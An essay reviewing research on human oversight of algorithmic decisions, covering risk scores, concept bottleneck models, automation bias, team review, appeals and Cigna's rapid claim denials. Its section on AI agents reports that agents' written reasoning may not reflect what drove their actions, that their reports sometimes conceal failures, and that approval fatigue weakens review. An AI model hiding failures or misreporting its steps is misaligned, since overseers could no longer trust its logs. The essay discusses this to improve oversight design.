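Robodebt was an error of arithmetic that affected anyone with an irregular income. Decisions can also treat some groups worse than others when the inputs are correct and the calculation is sound. A common response is to restrict the inputs, for example by removing ethnicity or sex. Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia University, warns against relying on this approach in *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”*, a post on the European Corporate Governance Institute's blog. She calls this mistake the "Input Fallacy", roughly the belief that controlling what goes into an algorithm is enough to make its output fair.

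Gillis bases the warning on a formal model she developed with Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin, in which an algorithm advises and a person decides. If the person is biased, removing a protected characteristic from the algorithm may fail to reduce the disparity between groups and can increase it.

When a risk score leaves out a factor, an assessor may fill the gap with her own prejudice. Suppose she wrongly believes that single mothers cheat far more often than other claimants. If the score doesn't account for household type, she may mentally raise every single mother's score. If it does, and single mothers turn out to be no riskier than anyone else, she has less excuse to adjust their scores.

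In Allegheny County, workers' decisions reduced the racial disparity. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that the tool alone, screening in as many cases as the workers did, would have screened in 66 per cent of reports involving Black children and 51 per cent of other reports. The workers screened in 62 and 53 per cent, a gap of 9 points instead of 15. The gap had also been 9 points before the county introduced the tool. These figures use the scores that workers saw, including any faults, so they don't show what would have happened with perfect inputs. AP separately reported that, according to Carnegie Mellon University researchers, the tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation in its first years. County officials replied that staff could always override the tool and called the research hypothetical.

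Human assessors can widen or narrow a disparity between groups, and inspecting the inputs won't reveal which. An input assessor can confirm that the facts in a file are right. To find out whether the office treats groups fairly, somebody has to compare the final decisions across many files, including what the human assessors did with the scores.

### Which sub-decisions can people inspect?

An assessor can usefully check a sub-decision if she can compare it with evidence and the software recalculates the outcome when she changes it. Systems differ a good deal in whether they allow this.

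*Rule-based* algorithms, which follow steps of the form "if X, then Y", are the easiest to check. Suppose the benefits software has the rule "if the address does not match the register, add 40 points to the fraud-risk score". An assessor can read the rule, see that an empty field triggered it, and take the 40 points off. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks organisations can generally arrange meaningful human intervention well for such algorithms. It is more cautious about *machine learning*, where a computer works out the link between input and output from data, because that link may be too complex for anyone to follow.

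A machine-learning system can still have parts that people can check if it consists of separate models in sequence. One model might estimate the mother's income and pass the figure to a second model that estimates the risk of fraud. The assessor may have no idea how the first model works, but she can see that €1.74 million is wrong and replace it with €17,400 before the second model runs. (An intermediate score on which the outcome depends heavily may itself count as a decision in law.)

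Software can also produce useful sub-decisions without showing them to the worker. Allegheny's tool calculated a placement score and a repeat-call score for every child, but the worker saw only the highest number. A 17 could mean that a child was likely to end up in care or that someone was likely to call the hotline again. Showing both scores would have required no new model. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens similarly suggests keeping assessors alert by showing separate risks of theft, burglary and vandalism instead of one general risk score.

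### Correcting a sub-decision inside a model

Most image-recognition models go straight from a picture to an answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied a design with a readable step in between. The model first predicts a set of features that a specialist would recognise, called *concepts*, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. If x is the image, the first stage computes the concepts c = g(x) and the second computes the answer y = f(c). The design is called a "bottleneck" because all information from the image has to pass through the concepts to reach the answer.

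One of the two tasks in the paper was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3. The model used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Suppose a radiologist sees that the model has classified a flaw in the image as a bone spur. She changes that one value, and the second stage recalculates the grade. The table shows this with invented numbers and a much simpler formula than the real model's.

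| | Model's prediction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bone spurs | 2 | 0 |
| Joint narrowing | 1 | 1 |
| Severity = 0.3 + 0.5 × spurs + 0.6 × narrowing | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Nearest grade | 2 | 1 |

She corrected a fact that she was well placed to judge, and the grade changed as a result, so she didn't have to overrule it or argue about it. Somebody else could then review the new grade, which is how staged review would use such a model.

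Koh and colleagues found that correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the model's typical error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3. The readable step did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, but on their other task, identifying bird species, the standard model was slightly more accurate when nobody made corrections.

An assessor's corrections can also make the result worse, even when they are accurate. The researchers trained one version of the x-ray model with little weight on getting the concepts right. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, presumably because the second stage had learned to work with values that no longer matched their labels.

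In these tests, a program looked up the true value of each concept and inserted it. No radiologist took part, so the results show how much an accurate correction helps, but not whether people would notice which values are wrong.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested this in what they describe as the first human studies of such models on joint tasks. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten images of skin conditions with the help of a model that was right about seven. They could move a slider to change any concept, such as "plaque" or "scale", and see the model's answer update. Seven of the twelve used the sliders, making 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's answer. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack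 with a model suggesting moves. Of the 52 who could correct concepts, 23 did.

The corrections brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants who could see the concepts but not change them did about as well. Furby and colleagues also report that people often trusted the model more after adjusting it, sometimes without good reason. The dermatology study is far too small to rule out a benefit, but it is a useful check on the simulations because almost half the experts never used the feature meant to help them.

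Most of the 2026 work still simulates the human. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the readable step is a written description of the image. The researchers took test images from the 20 categories the model most often got wrong and added one phrase typical of the correct category to each description. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, for example from 60.6 to 72.8 per cent on a set of flower photographs. However, the researchers had to know the correct category to choose the phrase. An assessor who knew it would not need the model, so these gains are better read as an upper limit.

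*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) increased the value of every concept that the image's labels listed as present. A mild increase best balanced fixing wrong answers against spoiling right ones. The researchers also ran a control with shuffled labels and concluded that the benefit depends on the concepts' names matching what the model has learned.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes correcting a predicted concept, for instance by telling the model that there are no dots on an unmarked patch of skin, from editing the raw input. This distinction fits staged review well. The paper's test procedure also limits how many concepts a person may correct, and the paper notes that the value of corrections depends on which concepts and cases people are asked to look at. An office with three minutes per file would also have to choose what to check, and it would do best to show the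 assessor the sub-decisions that most affect the outcome.

All of this research pairs one real or simulated person with a model, mainly to classify images, and none of it tests a team. A specialist can verify a bone spur in an image at a glance, but a benefit claim has no feature that can be checked so easily.

### One score, nothing to correct

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings in which teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams also received a single score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from 460 variables. These teams first reviewed the family's history and the new report, reached a view together, and only then looked at the score. This is close to duplicate review, except that the members discussed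 each case instead of judging it independently.

The caseworkers knew little about what went into the score. Several said they hadn't read the training materials or didn't know which records the model used. Some expected a high score because a parent had a criminal record, although this model didn't use parents' criminal records. The caseworkers sometimes made a game of guessing the score before opening it.

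When a score differed from their own judgment, the teams usually speculated about why, suggesting for example that the model gave too much weight to old reports or to alcohol. They may well have been right, but they couldn't check their explanations or correct the score. They could only accept it or ignore it. Eiermann and colleagues found just two cases in which a score changed the decision, and no statistical association between the teams' decisions and the scores. Ignoring the scores protects families from bad ones, but it also means that the teams don't benefit from good ones.

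An explanation produced after the fact only partly solves the problem. Suppose the benefits software outputs a fraud-risk score of 87 with the message "main factor: address". The assessor now knows where to look, but the message only describes the calculation and isn't part of it, so if she deletes the word "address", the score stays at 87.

Koh and colleagues tested this kind of explanation on their x-rays. They trained a simple formula, called a *probe*, to read concepts such as bone spurs off the internal numbers of a standard model with no concepts. The probe's readings were less accurate than the concepts in a bottleneck model, with a typical error of 0.68 versus 0.53. Even a perfect probe would not have allowed corrections, because nobody knows how to change the internal numbers so that the model treats the bone spur as absent without changing anything else. Models that predict the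 concepts and the answer side by side can be even more misleading. The screen would show "bone spur" next to "severe" as though one led to the other, but changing the first would not affect the second.

When a score is opaque, reviewers can intervene only at the inputs or the final result. Someone can correct the inputs and rerun the model, however complex it is. Otherwise, overriding the result is left to the final assessor. An office that buys such a tool loses the middle stage of staged review, which makes the input check more important.

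### AI agents and the flood of intermediate steps

AI agents have the opposite problem. An *agent* is a system, usually based on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. An agent handling the mother's claim might search the population register, request her tax record, write to her employer and draft a decision. It would record each step in ordinary language, so reviewers would have plenty of sub-decisions to inspect.

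There may be far too many sub-decisions to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. If an agent took 150 steps per claim and an assessor needed 20 seconds to check each step, she would spend 50 minutes on every claim. The office's 10,000 claims would take more than 8,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people.

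Agents that pause to ask for permission don't necessarily make this easier. Users who have to approve one request after another develop what the paper calls "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers take shortcuts such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says.

The record can also mislead. An agent's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its actions, and its reports sometimes conceal failures. A log entry that reads "address checked, no match" may therefore be more an after-the-fact explanation than a real intermediate result. An assessor who wants to rely on it has to look up the address in the register herself.

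Mitchell and colleagues reject the alternative of reviewing only the end result, because they think it misses too many errors and comes too late to reverse some actions. They recommend building deliberate interruptions into the software and rotating staff before their attention fades. Their position paper draws together other people's research, much of it about programmers, and doesn't test these remedies.

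Sharing the log among several assessors would give each of them less to read, but a mistake at step 12 may be clear only to someone who has seen step 3. It is more practical to choose in advance a few steps at which the agent has to stop for review. For the benefit claim, it could stop when it settles on an income figure, so that someone can compare the figure with a payslip, and again before it writes to the employer, since nobody can take back a letter saying that the office suspects the claimant of fraud.

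## What is left for the person who reviews the final output?

Suppose the earlier checks worked. The file now lists the mother's income as €1,450 a month and has a code for her protected address, and the software has recalculated the result. The final assessor's job is to judge the claim as a whole, and repeating any of these checks would waste her time.

The parts of a file can each be correct and still not fit together. A payslip confirms the income of €1,450, and a lease confirms a rent of €1,500. Neither document is suspicious on its own, but anyone who sees both will wonder how the mother pays for food. Her parents may help, or there may be a second income. The EDPS, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), recommends that a benefits system hand unclear cases to a person, for instance when income records conflict with the declared income. It also warns that many systems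 cannot detect unusual cases, so an office can't rely on the software to flag them.

A result can also apply a rule correctly even though the rule doesn't suit the person. If the office stops the benefit of anyone who misses two appointments, somebody has to consider that this claimant missed hers because her child was in hospital. How far the assessor may bend the rule depends on the law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) writes that officials should treat everyone alike and also respond to individual circumstances, and that no balance between the two is objectively right.

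Finally, a fact outside the data can change the answer. Psychologists call such facts *broken-leg cues*, after Paul Meehl's example in which an algorithm predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but he has just broken his leg. They are too rare to be part of the formula. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm that allocates kidneys. It may take account of the distance between donor and recipient, but Hawaii is so remote that a human reviewer might justifiably make an exception for a patient there.

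### How individuals perform

Green collected 41 policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because most studies find that people are bad at judging an algorithm's results.

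People err both by accepting algorithms' outputs and by overriding them. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk scores, typically to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Some overrides may be right, because a judge may know something that the algorithm doesn't, but that can hardly explain the racial difference. Green acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, where call workers corrected many errors.

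Expertise offers reviewers limited protection against an AI system's mistakes. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones.

### The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment

The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an algorithm from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured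 men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used neither characteristic.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had the fair AI and some had the generic AI. Those with an AI saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well.

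They followed the two AIs equally. Without an AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove their existing nationality bias.

Participants ignored much of the AIs' advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. But participants didn't single out the discriminatory advice to ignore. An office that worries only about rubber-stamping would miss this problem, because its assessors would appear to be thinking for themselves.

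Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Their data only partly support this, because participants' preferences influenced their choices no more with an AI than without one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system that includes clear guidelines and continuous monitoring of outcomes. The report doesn't test whether a second or third assessor would have helped.

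In follow-up interviews, professionals said their value lay in judging an applicant's specific situation. They had no chance to show this in the experiment, because they saw only six characteristics per applicant and could not ask questions.

### When a human reviewer adds accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as they do in most benefit decisions.

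Much depends on who is better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
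| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a final assessor should concentrate on the missed appointments or the puzzling rent, because she can find out more about them than the software knows. She shouldn't spend her time re-estimating the fraud risk, since the software estimates it better.

The experiments only slightly support dividing the work this way. Just three of the 106 gave people and AI separate sub-tasks in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could easily be due to chance. In almost all the others, the person received the AI's input on the whole question and then decided.

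Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI in 420 papers. Combinations of a person and AI beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). This time, dividing the labour between person and AI was associated with better results, although the researchers warn that other features of those experiments may explain this. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small human audits, so the exact figures need some caution.

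About 85 per cent of the results in the 2024 analysis come from tasks where people chose between fixed options, and in most of these the AI had answered the same question. This is good evidence against using a person as a second predictor when the software predicts better, but much weaker evidence about whether a person can recognise an unsuitable rule. Neither analysis compares one reviewer with several, so they don't show whether duplicate or staged review would work better.

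### A final check in 1.2 seconds

Some organisations don't give the final assessor a chance to use her judgement. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum investigated the health insurer Cigna. An algorithm at Cigna checked whether the company accepted each test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If it didn't, a company doctor signed the refusal. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

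That adds up to about 100 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One recalled that signing 50 took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told the reporters that neither a doctor nor a nurse reviewed these claims.

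One of the refusals was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor then reviewed his file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. This is only one case, but the error was corrected by a reviewer from outside the company after a second reviewer who applied the company's reasoning had let it stand.

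Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this arrangement *quasi-automation*, in which a person rubber-stamps the results of an otherwise completely automated process. He proposes seven criteria for recognising it. Four concern the reviewer's time, qualifications, support, and access to all the relevant information. The fifth is whether she has to adapt to the system or the system serves her. The sixth is liability, because an organisation may employ a person mainly to take the blame when the system fails. The last is agency, meaning that she has the authority to change decisions and regularly does so.

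Cigna's doctors were highly qualified, but qualifications are of little use to a reviewer who doesn't open the file. Meeting one criterion therefore doesn't make up for failing another, and an office can't compensate for a lack of time by hiring better people.

Wagner's agency criterion needs to be applied with care, because a reviewer who almost never disagrees with the algorithm may be a rubber stamp, or the algorithm may almost never be wrong. In staged review, a low override rate at the end could also mean that the earlier assessors did their jobs well. The rate can also be low because, as the EDPS points out, reviewers may hesitate to override a system in case it later turns out to have been right.

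### Score first, or own judgement first?

Officials who work with an algorithm usually see its assessment first and then confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared this order with the reverse in two experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI's assessment matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the people saw the assessment before giving their own judgement, and the rest saw it afterwards. Across the two experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it first.

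This design shows how people handle bad advice, but an office also wants its staff to benefit from good advice. In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, described by Agudo and colleagues, participants estimated the chance that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Some saw estimates from an algorithm that was sometimes wrong. Those who made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's and then revised theirs were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's estimate first or not at all. In another study, by Buçinca and colleagues, people who had to give an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion followed wrong suggestions less often, though they still followed some.

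The evidence favours having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the score. Showing them the score first is quicker but less accurate, although the meta-analyses suggest that people usually do better with an AI's advice than without it.

A third option is to withhold the earlier assessors' notes as well until the final assessor has recorded a first view. None of these experiments tested this. The closest existing practice is blind verification in fingerprint laboratories, where a second examiner works without knowing the first one's conclusion. The notes in staged review also contain facts that the final assessor needs, so a sensible compromise would be to show her the corrected income and the reason for the blank address, but hide the fraud-risk score and remarks such as "looks fine to me" until she has recorded her own view.

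### Reviewing only on appeal

Cohen and colleagues propose instead that the algorithm decide every case and a person review only those that someone appeals. This saves expert time, and they argue that involving people in every initial decision often makes the decisions worse. Appeals also bring in new information. A mother, for example, can explain why her address field is empty. If one team handles all the appeals, it may notice patterns across cases.

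The invented benefits office illustrates the efficiency argument. Suppose that the algorithm refuses 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, 300 of them wrongly, and that its other 100 errors are overpayments. If 5 per cent of refused claimants appeal, at the same rate for right and wrong refusals, the reviewer reads 100 files and can correct 15 errors. The single final assessor in the earlier example read 10,000 files to find 118 errors. A reviewer of appeals can therefore catch more than ten times as many errors per file.

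But 285 wrongly refused claimants get nothing, and nobody appeals an overpayment. Appeals would correct as many errors as the final assessor does only if about 39 per cent of the wrongly refused claimants appealed and won. Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to exercise that right.

Appeal rates vary widely. The 5 per cent is Cigna's own estimate for refusals under its bulk system. PBS News Hour reported that American health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of them. The rate was about one in five when Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans refused to approve a procedure in advance, according to figures from a congressional committee chair that ProPublica reported. About 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. People with strong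 cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 80 per cent of all the refusals were wrong, but some of the patients who didn't appeal probably had good cases too.

Cohen and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest free "appeal assistants", similar to public defenders, or a financial reward for people who win their appeals. They also consider fees and penalties for frivolous appeals, which would protect the reviewers' time but discourage some of the people who most need help. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing these designs with other forms of human review.

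An office can use different systems for different decisions. It could have an assessor read the 2,000 proposed refusals before they take effect, and leave the 8,000 payments to random checks and appeals. Some errors would still get through, including small underpayments that claimants never notice. Van Terheyden, a doctor himself, did notice his refusal, but the outside reviewer's decision came seven months after the blood test.

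## Do teams catch more machine errors than individuals in experiments?

In most laboratory experiments, two people checking the same machine have caught no more of its errors than one person alone. The clearest exception is when both people expect feedback on their own performance. These experiments all test duplicate review or something close to it, so they are better evidence about adding a second checker than about giving each checker a different stage.

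### Two people in a simulated cockpit

Some of the earliest experiments used simple flight simulations. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, first describes a test with 80 students who worked alone. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

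Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 0.18 of the same six. The aid still helped overall. Its users responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the other students. But students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown the errors.

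The second experiment tested whether a crew would do better. Of its 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Both were responsible for noticing events.

The crews did no better than the individuals. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and having a second person did not significantly change either number. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same result in *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

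This null result is unlikely to be due to a small sample. Missing 1.85 of six events is a miss rate of 31 per cent. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, both would miss the same event about 10 per cent of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews and 48 individuals, and the spread of scores that Skitka reports, the experiment should easily have detected a drop from 1.85 to 0.6, though it could have missed a much smaller benefit.

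The set-up was somewhat unfair to the crews, because the co-pilot also had sums to do and could prevent an error only by speaking up before the pilot acted. The extra work was realistic, though, since the second assessor in a benefits office also has other work.

Skitka also tried some simpler remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect. Telling participants that they must verify instructions, rather than that they could, made no clear difference. Explaining the two kinds of error and people's tendency to rely too much on automation cut the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59. The explanation didn't help participants notice events that the aid failed to announce, perhaps because a missed event, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people nothing to check.

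Researchers at NASA Ames ran a parallel study with professional pilots and found that two-person crews made these errors too. The study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a crew is safer than one pilot.

### Watching the same machine

The cockpit experiment doesn't explain why the second person added so little. A series of experiments from the Technische Universität Berlin examined how much checking people do when they have a partner. Participants did several tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant, including monitoring and cross-checking an automated process.

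In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey assigned 36 people to monitor and cross-check automation either alone or with a partner. Those with a partner cross-checked less, and the two partners' combined checks did not differ significantly from those of one person working alone.

Social loafing is the obvious explanation, and if it is right, people should make more effort when someone can see what each of them contributes. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* tested this with 46 people in three groups. The first group worked alone. The second was told that a crewmate would monitor the same process in parallel. The third was told the same, and also that they would get feedback on their individual monitoring. The second group cross-checked less than the other two and was more likely to miss surprise failures. Expecting feedback reduced the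 loafing.

Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that repeated the comparison. People who worked with a partner and expected only the team's performance to count found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' findings combined, these teams did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, each did about as well as someone working alone, and together they found more failures than an individual.

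A second person should normally still help even if each partner finds 25 per cent fewer failures than someone working alone. Suppose someone working alone finds 60 of 100 failures. Each partner then finds 45, and together they would find about 70 if their misses were independent. The team would find only 60 if the second partner caught just 15 of the 55 failures that the first missed, instead of about 25. So unless people working alone already found almost 90 per cent of the failures, the partners probably tended to miss the same ones, or the experiments were too small to detect the remaining benefit. Even if an office stops partners from loafing, they may still miss the same failures.

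### Checking before or after a colleague

The partners in these experiments monitored the process at the same time. Offices more often check files in sequence, which gives each assessor a different reason to make less effort. A mistake seems less serious to the first assessor because someone else will look at the file, and less likely to the second because someone already has.

The second assessor's reasoning is understandable. In the invented benefits office, with 400 errors in 10,000 claims, a lone assessor would find an error in one file out of 25. If a first assessor catches 95 per cent of the errors, only one in 500 of the files that reach the second assessor is still wrong, and she could work for days without finding anything. A better first assessor leaves her fewer errors to catch, which makes it easier for her to conclude that checking is pointless.

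*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an earlier study by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first made almost no errors, they checked less and less often, and as a result missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

The first assessor's situation is more like that of the crewmates in the chemical plant, who checked less after only hearing that someone else would be monitoring too. But their partner worked in parallel, so this is indirect evidence about someone who knows that a colleague will check afterwards.

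*Lean back or lean in?* replaced the first checker with a robot. The 42 participants, all students, looked for scratches, cracks and soldering faults in 320 blurred images of circuit boards. They had to move a small window over each image to see any part clearly, which let the researchers measure how much of each board they examined. Half the participants worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first 240 boards, but five defects among the last 80 had no mark.

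People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects, and those working after the robot found 3.3. With so few participants, the difference is only just statistically significant. The two groups uncovered about the same area of each board, took about as long, and said they had tried equally hard. The researchers suggest that people working after the robot looked at the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

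Another possible explanation is that the robot group had less practice. By the time the robot first missed a defect, the people working alone had searched boards with 72 unmarked defects, while the robot group had not had an unmarked defect to find since a short exercise before the task. Under either explanation, an office that judges its second assessors by the minutes they spend on a file would miss the problem, since both groups would have passed that test.

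This experiment is partly about a single person and a machine, as the first cockpit study was. In that study, the students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the instruments made more errors of both kinds. People can apparently put in less effort when they have a machine to rely on, much as they do with a colleague, and an assessor in a team has both.

### Groups that discuss the AI's advice

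Most of the people in these experiments watched a process or searched for defects. A benefits decision involves more judgement, and colleagues may talk about it before they decide. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) recruited 326 people online to test whether discussion helps.

Participants predicted whether criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, they saw eight facts, such as age, criminal record and current charge, and the prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several American states have used. Some participants decided alone, while the others discussed each case in a chatroom until their group agreed.

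The groups were not significantly more accurate than the individuals and did not understand the algorithm any better. They followed its recommendations more often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. The additional errors presumably offset the gains, which would explain why accuracy hardly changed.

The chat records suggest why groups relied on the algorithm. Members used its prediction as a starting point for their own opinions, and sometimes to break the tie when they disagreed. Settling disagreements this way can make two assessors worse than one at catching the algorithm's errors.

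Suppose two assessors each have a 60 per cent chance of spotting a wrong result, independently of each other. Both will spot it 36 per cent of the time, only one will 48 per cent of the time, and neither will 16 per cent of the time. If someone settles every disagreement correctly, the pair stops 84 per cent of wrong results. If the algorithm's result stands whenever they disagree, the pair stops only 36 per cent, fewer than the 60 per cent that one assessor would stop alone. Disagreement between assessors is one of the few signs an office gets that a result may be wrong, and the office loses that sign if it defaults to the algorithm's result.

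The groups did have some advantages. They were more confident than individuals when overturning a wrong recommendation, which could matter in an office where staff hesitate to contradict the software. Their decisions were also fairer by one measure, which compares accuracy for defendants of different races. Chiang and colleagues found that groups whose members had different styles of thinking relied less on the algorithm than more uniform groups. The varied groups were neither more accurate nor fairer, however, so choosing a varied team may not be enough to improve decisions.

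When the team sees the algorithm's output probably matters too. Participants saw the prediction from the start, whereas the caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, agreed on a view before they opened the score, and the score hardly ever changed their decision. The two studies differ in too many other ways to say how much of the difference in results is due to timing, but it fits the evidence that individuals do better when they form their own judgement first.

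### When everyone gets the same advice

Assessors who never talk to each other can still make the same mistakes if they all see the same advice. Fügener and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, found that AI advice can make people's answers more alike and so weaken them as a group. A group is useful because one member may know what another does not, and shared advice can remove this benefit even while it improves each member's judgement.

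In an invented example, an assessor without an AI judges 70 per cent of cases correctly, and the AI is right in 80 per cent of cases. Assessors who see its advice are right 90 per cent of the time when the AI is right, but only 30 per cent when it is wrong. In the table, the assessors vote without discussing the case, and the majority decides.

| Number of assessors | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Correct without AI, in cases the AI gets wrong | Correct with AI, in cases the AI gets wrong |
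|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 78% | 70% | 30% |
| Three | 78% | 82% | 78% | 22% |
| Nine | 90% | 82% | 90% | 10% |

The AI makes a single assessor more accurate and slightly improves a group of three, but nine assessors do better without it. The last two columns matter most for an office that employs people to catch the software's errors. In the cases they cover, adding assessors makes the majority more likely to be right without the AI's advice but less likely with it, because most assessors who see the advice lean towards the wrong answer and a vote amplifies that lean.

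Real assessors won't match these percentages, and few offices would put nine people on a benefit claim. But the example shows that an office that tested its assessors only one at a time would see that the AI raised their scores from 70 to 78 per cent, but not that it made them worse as a check on the AI.

The most direct remedy is to withhold the AI's advice from at least one assessor. That assessor would be right in 70 per cent of the cases the AI gets wrong, more than twice the rate of an advised colleague. As in staged review, though, the assessor's objection would have to count even if no colleague agreed.

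### Would separate tasks make a difference?

Staged review removes some of the conditions that encourage loafing. According to research summarised in *Lean back or lean in?*, people loaf more when nobody can identify or evaluate their contribution, when they think the task has little value, when a colleague is already doing it well, and when their work duplicates someone else's. If only one assessor compares the mother's form with her payslip, nobody duplicates the assessor's work, and it is clear who should have caught the missing decimal mark if it goes uncorrected. The assessor's effort should also seem more worthwhile, because nobody has removed errors before her. And since she works before there is a score, the score cannot lead both her and the person who decides the case to the same wrong answer.

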